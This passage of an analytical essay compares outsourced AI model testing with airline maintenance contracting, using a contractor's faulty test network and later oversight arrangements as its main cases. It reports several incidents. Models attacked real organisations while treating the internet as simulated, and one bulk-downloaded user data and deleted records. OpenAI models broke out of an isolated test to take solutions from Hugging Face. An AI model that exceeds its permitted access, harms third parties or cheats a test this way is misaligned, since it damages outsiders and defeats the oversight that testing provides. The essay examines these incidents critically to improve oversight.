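Irregular said all the disclosures referred to the same underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". It had switched off the affected test and reviewed the logs, and said it had fixed the problem before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. Lahav later said "it was solved during the same day where everything happened". He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the fault, since the intrusions took place over several months.

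All the developers described unintended internet access in Irregular's tests, which supports the claim of a common cause. But Irregular went further and wrote that the problem came from "a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic reported that its first three incidents involved three different scenarios, and only one of them had the unlucky company name. In its post, Irregular discusses that scenario in detail but does not mention the software package or the scan of 9,000 targets.

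Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made the same objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he said. He also noticed that Irregular gave three explanations for the shared name: its staff made an oversight, the real website was obscure, and new websites can appear after engineers have designed a test. Irregular proposed checking names again before each run, which mainly addresses the third explanation, but its post did not establish that the website had appeared after the test was designed.

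Irregular gave no total for the incidents, only phrases such as "a handful", and left out the dates of the intrusions. Woodward said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The UK government's AI Security Institute, which had its own incident that summer, had published the number of events, the models involved and when it detected the events.

The developers' reports do not give a reliable total of the organisations affected. Anthropic's first three incidents involved three organisations in total, Google's involved three, and OpenAI's and Meta's involved one each, which makes eight. Anthropic's fourth incident adds more organisations. But Irregular wrote that models from several customers had attacked the website with the shared name, so the eight probably include that company more than once. The developers have not named the victims, so outsiders cannot remove the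 duplicates. The count also leaves out most of the 15 systems that ran the harmful package.

### How much of the blame belongs to the models

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that the incidents were a problem of supplier management because they had a common cause, a single badly configured test network. If four developers had independently lost control of four models, the incidents would have been evidence about the models' capabilities.

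Anthropic had taken a similar view in July, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. In reaching that view, it relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the real internet as part of a simulation.

In September Anthropic revised this diagnosis, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what it wrote. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

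Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped by itself in the original run but kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck. The company concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the company had not mentioned in July.

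In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models always wrote first that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case, so the figures may not predict how they would behave on the real internet.

Anthropic still thinks that none of the four incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network, which supports Constantin's reading and Lahav's claim that the configuration was at fault. But the models' behaviour affected how much damage followed. Irregular wrote that the attacks on the website with the shared name revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could have broken into it. That is a fair point about hacking ability, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 carried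 on after recognising that its target was real, while Gemini, by Google's account, stopped.

### The breach from OpenAI's own tests

The Hugging Face breach, which prompted Anthropic's search, did not involve an evaluation contractor. It happened during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, run in what the company called a "highly isolated environment". The models could reach the outside only through a piece of software, made by another company but hosted by OpenAI, that supplied them with code packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in this software and then broke into Hugging Face's live systems, where, according to OpenAI, they obtained solutions to the test.

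Irregular's network was open by mistake, which a simple check of the connection before the test would have exposed. The same check would not have exposed OpenAI's fault, because its network was closed and its models broke out of it. Doing the work in-house did not prevent a serious breach, though OpenAI's was technically harder to prevent than Irregular's.

In-house teams also make the simpler kind of mistake. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found various configuration errors that its models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the test environment. Anthropic did not explain why these errors did less harm than Irregular's, so it is hard to tell whether it had protected its tests better or was just luckier.

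The UK institute's incident shows that monitoring can work quickly. The institute had deliberately given models internet access for a test that began on 25 July, and some of them went beyond its intended limits. OpenAI wrote that the institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and that the institute identified the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. METR (2026), which also tests models for developers, reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of models hacking outsiders.

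In October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by Claude on outside websites, some run by US government agencies. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that one model had submitted a tip about a homicide to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact, and it restricted some internet access during its own training. The same day, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents.

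## What the airline cases suggest about outsourced AI safety work

AI developers pay contractors to do safety work for which the developers are responsible, such as rating a model's answers, attacking the model to find faults, or running its test environment. They also let outsiders check whether they are doing that work properly. Similarly, SabreTech did contract work for ValuJet, and FAA inspectors were supposed to check both companies. The ValuJet case shows the danger of contract work that the customer does not watch. It is not an argument against outside checks, since the NTSB complained that the FAA had done too little checking at the contractors' hangars.

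The same company can both assess an AI developer's models and run the network used to test them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a questionnaire about AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI listed Pattern Labs, later renamed Irregular, among the "independent third party labs" that gave it "an additional layer of validation". Irregular may well have given OpenAI an independent opinion of what the models could do. But it was also running the test network, and its independence from OpenAI did not mean that anyone was checking Irregular.

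### Contractors who do the developer's work

The best-documented contractors are the people who rate chatbots' answers. Google gets many of its raters from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. According to Fortune (2025), a union told the US labour board in February 2025 that GlobalLogic managed about 1,800 people who rated, labelled and trained Google's AI products. The union alleged that GlobalLogic had illegally stopped these workers from discussing their pay and had fired one for starting such conversations.

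That September the Guardian published an investigation by Varsha Bansal, which is reproduced in Casilli's (2025) *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. The investigation opens with Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas whom a recruiter had approached in 2024. Her work included flagging violent and sexually explicit material produced by Google's Gemini, according to Briefly's summary, *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*. The job description had not mentioned this, and her induction included no warnings. She had dozens of tasks a day and about ten minutes for each. Another rater, who was editing answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, described pressure to work faster. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* puts the raters' pay at $16 to $21 an hour.

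Google replied that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because an end-play check also only measured wear in the jackscrew assembly, and a wrong reading could still leave a worn part in service.

Some raters came through GlobalLogic's subcontractors, which put them a step further from Google. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that GlobalLogic paid the "super raters" it hired directly $28 to $32 an hour, while those who came through subcontractors got $18 to $22. Super raters included writers and teachers who reviewed and rewrote Gemini's answers. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* relayed an allegation that GlobalLogic was gradually replacing experienced raters with the lower-paid ones. Google, GlobalLogic and the subcontractors formed three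 layers, as Air Midwest and its two contractors did at Huntington.

The work can also be irregular. Uber supplies contractors for Google's AI too, and some of them got almost full-time hours while others got none, according to Business Insider reporting collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. One worker, who had already trained Google's AI through another company, lost the Uber job after about a week without explanation.

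Most of this evidence comes from workers and a union in dispute with the companies, and much of the rating work concerns answer quality, not safety. The reports show short training, time pressure and high turnover, which were also present in SabreTech's hangar. None of them measured whether hurried or poorly paid raters make more mistakes, or showed that the ratings were bad.

Other contract work is highly skilled. OpenAI had outside groups test how well GPT-5 could hack and plan laboratory experiments, and whether it would deceive people or undermine their oversight. In November 2026 OpenAI brought in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, to monitor training and help correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI called Goodfire an "embedded assessor", but said its findings were mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,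 welcomed the help but thought it looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". His description seems right. Goodfire may make the models safer, but someone else would have to check its work.

### Outsiders who check the developer

An outside check is most useful when the outsider can disagree with the developer in public, as METR did in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, which had seen unpublished material, did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

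METR published another report on Anthropic in November, after about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

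Both reviews began before the developers made their newer promises. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to get such access. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which study AI models for safety risks.

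The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The information on METR comes from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR*. The information on Apollo comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Mowshowitz, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
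|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for user data, legal information and details of model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share almost anything outside those three categories | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not on an approved list |
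| Publication | METR publishes its analysis. Anthropic may ask for redactions in categories fixed beforehand | Apollo publishes two reports. OpenAI may ask to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. However, Apollo can explain publicly how these conditions limited its work, so readers will at least know where its evidence was incomplete.

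Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Von Arx also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said embedded auditing would work only if auditors had an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

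The Alaska record supports the critics on this point. The FAA panel relied mainly on presentations by Alaska's managers when it decided in 2001 that the airline had kept its promises, and mechanics were still doing the end-play check incorrectly the next year. An assessor who can talk freely only to approved staff could be misled in the same way, even if those staff are all honest.

Korbak is not a neutral witness, because OpenAI fired him and two colleagues in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. He and Mikita Balesni, one of those colleagues, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If they are, adding names to the approved list will not help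 much.

Even generous access is of limited use to a small team. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that, because there was so much material, the team left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One FAA inspector overseeing a dozen repair stations faced a similar problem and also had to sample.

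### Questions for a testing contract

The airline cases suggest six questions that a developer should settle before it hires an evaluation contractor. The public record contains answers to some of them for Irregular.

| Question | Airline case behind it | Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the contractor's staff? | Neither ValuJet nor SabreTech taught the workers to recognise hazardous materials | Unknown |
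| Who supplies what the task needs? | Nobody obtained the safety caps | Irregular supplied the network, but no check confirmed that it was closed |
| What does delay cost? | SabreTech owed ValuJet $2,500 a day | Irregular usually had 48 to 72 hours. Any penalty is unknown |
| Can the developer's representative stop the work? | ValuJet's representatives could not supervise SabreTech's workers | Anthropic stopped its tests once it saw signs of the fault, but it had not watched most of them live |
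| Do faults found at the contractor reach every client? | The FAA's records did not always link a repair station's faults to its customers | Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and says it told the other affected developers in late July |
| Can anyone recheck past work? | SabreTech did not track what each shift had done | Anthropic could search its old runs, though its first search missed a batch |

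The answer about stopping work is less reassuring than it looks because, as at Huntington, a manager can stop only the work he is there to see. Some of the AI runs lasted more than 30 hours, so even a representative with full authority to stop a test would need an alarm that went off when a model reached an outside address.

A column in the security publication SC Media makes detailed proposals on the last two questions. It argues that most testing contracts require the contractor to report an incident only if it affects the client's own test. It proposes requiring the contractor to report any serious fault in equipment or settings that the client's tests had used, even if the fault was found during another client's test. The client could then ask which of its earlier runs the fault had affected.

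To make that possible, the contractor would keep a dated record of every run, listing the version of the test environment, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets, and which safeguards were on or off. The columnist thinks the largest AI developers usually get this information from their contractors anyway, but that smaller customers need the contract to guarantee it.

According to Martin, Irregular's spokesperson told him in August that there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether this meant faulty settings or undisclosed incidents. A clause giving a client the right to have its old runs checked could remove that uncertainty for the client. It would not help the public, because the contract would entitle only the client to an answer.

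How the contractor makes the record also matters. SabreTech had signed work cards for the safety caps, but they were false. Software that merely copies the intended network settings into a file will repeat the same error for every run. If the software instead tries to connect to the internet and records the result, it will reveal an open connection before the model starts work. Someone still has to read the result and have the authority to delay the test.

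### Who must agree when a developer changes its tests

Alaska needed the FAA's consent for some of its longer intervals. AI developers can usually change their testing policies without asking any outside body.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company must assess a model's dangerous capabilities. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Under the policy, changes needed approval from the board of directors, after it consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, but they did not need a regulator's approval.

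The new interval was better designed than Alaska's in one respect. Anthropic also had to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. A model that advanced quickly would therefore be due for reassessment before the six months were up. But Alaska had dropped the flight-hour limit that would have made jackscrew maintenance due earlier on heavily used planes.

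The stated reason is sensible, since a hurried test can miss a capability that a careful one would find. But an airline could say the same about a rushed inspection, and an outsider would want to see how much the tests had improved before agreeing to less frequent testing. An outside approver would be of little use without evidence on the particular test the developer wanted to run less often. The FAA lacked that kind of evidence for Alaska's jackscrew.

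### What the rules require

US federal policy on outside AI auditors rests on promises. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page in which they voluntarily agreed to four layers of control. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) summarises them:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and stop them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
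2. An internal team verifies that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. Outside auditors independently assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews the audit reports and enforces repairs.

The first layer describes what failed in Irregular's tests, and the third would let someone other than the developer notice such failures. But the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

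The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would also "aim to" have the board committees meet by the end of January.

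The companies have considerable freedom in how they meet these commitments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its four assessors supported its obligations under the accord. But OpenAI gave them different jobs and different access, and METR's assignment was narrower than the assessment it had proposed. An airline would have a similar advantage if it could choose its own FAA inspector and decide which hangars to show him.

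Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance services and could gain business from stricter requirements for auditors. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out holding shares in the company they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These could matter because, according to a report Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

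Other federal measures either are voluntary or apply after something has gone wrong. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several developers. A government task force is considering how existing liability law applies to them. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can make a developer more careful afterward, as SabreTech's prosecution may have done for repair stations, but it does not provide on-site inspection.

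The European Union is more specific about outside testing. Developers can use its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if they have searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter as long as a handful of small organisations do most outside evaluations.

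### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers have no agreed equivalent of the fixed wear limit that airline mechanics had for the jackscrew nut. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about a model outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that the results become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of models working together.

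This objection is strong against any rule that would require an outsider to certify a model as safe, but much weaker against the contract questions above. Checking whether a supposedly closed network is connected to the internet, or whether a contractor has told all its clients about a fault, doesn't require a theory of machine behaviour.

The FAA could halt ValuJet's growth by changing one document, but no US agency has comparable power over an AI developer. This makes the airline remedies harder to copy. It also gives a developer more reason to watch its contractors closely, since there is no equivalent of the FAA's principal inspector to catch what it misses.

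There are also too few AI accidents to measure a trend or to estimate whether contracted testing fails more often than in-house testing. Rose's basic comparison gave only weak evidence even with three decades of airline data. The AI record consists largely of one contractor's faulty network and several unrelated escapes and errors, all within about a year and none as disastrous as the two crashes.

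Outside specialists may be better at the job. In 2025 testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's own testing had missed. The testers first thought the product's defences made the weaknesses harmless, but specialists in security and in AI worked out together how an attacker could get round those defences, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A small developer would struggle to employ such a team full-time, just as Reno Air could not justify its own heavy-maintenance base.

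Specialists can also be more independent than employees, depending on who pays them. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees for its evaluations, but it accepts access to models and free use of them from the companies it assesses. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was money, because evaluators need a viable way to support themselves. An evaluator whose next contract depends on the developer could feel the same pressure to finish on time as SabreTech did. The developer can reduce some of that pressure by paying the same fee whether or not the test finds a problem or delays a release.
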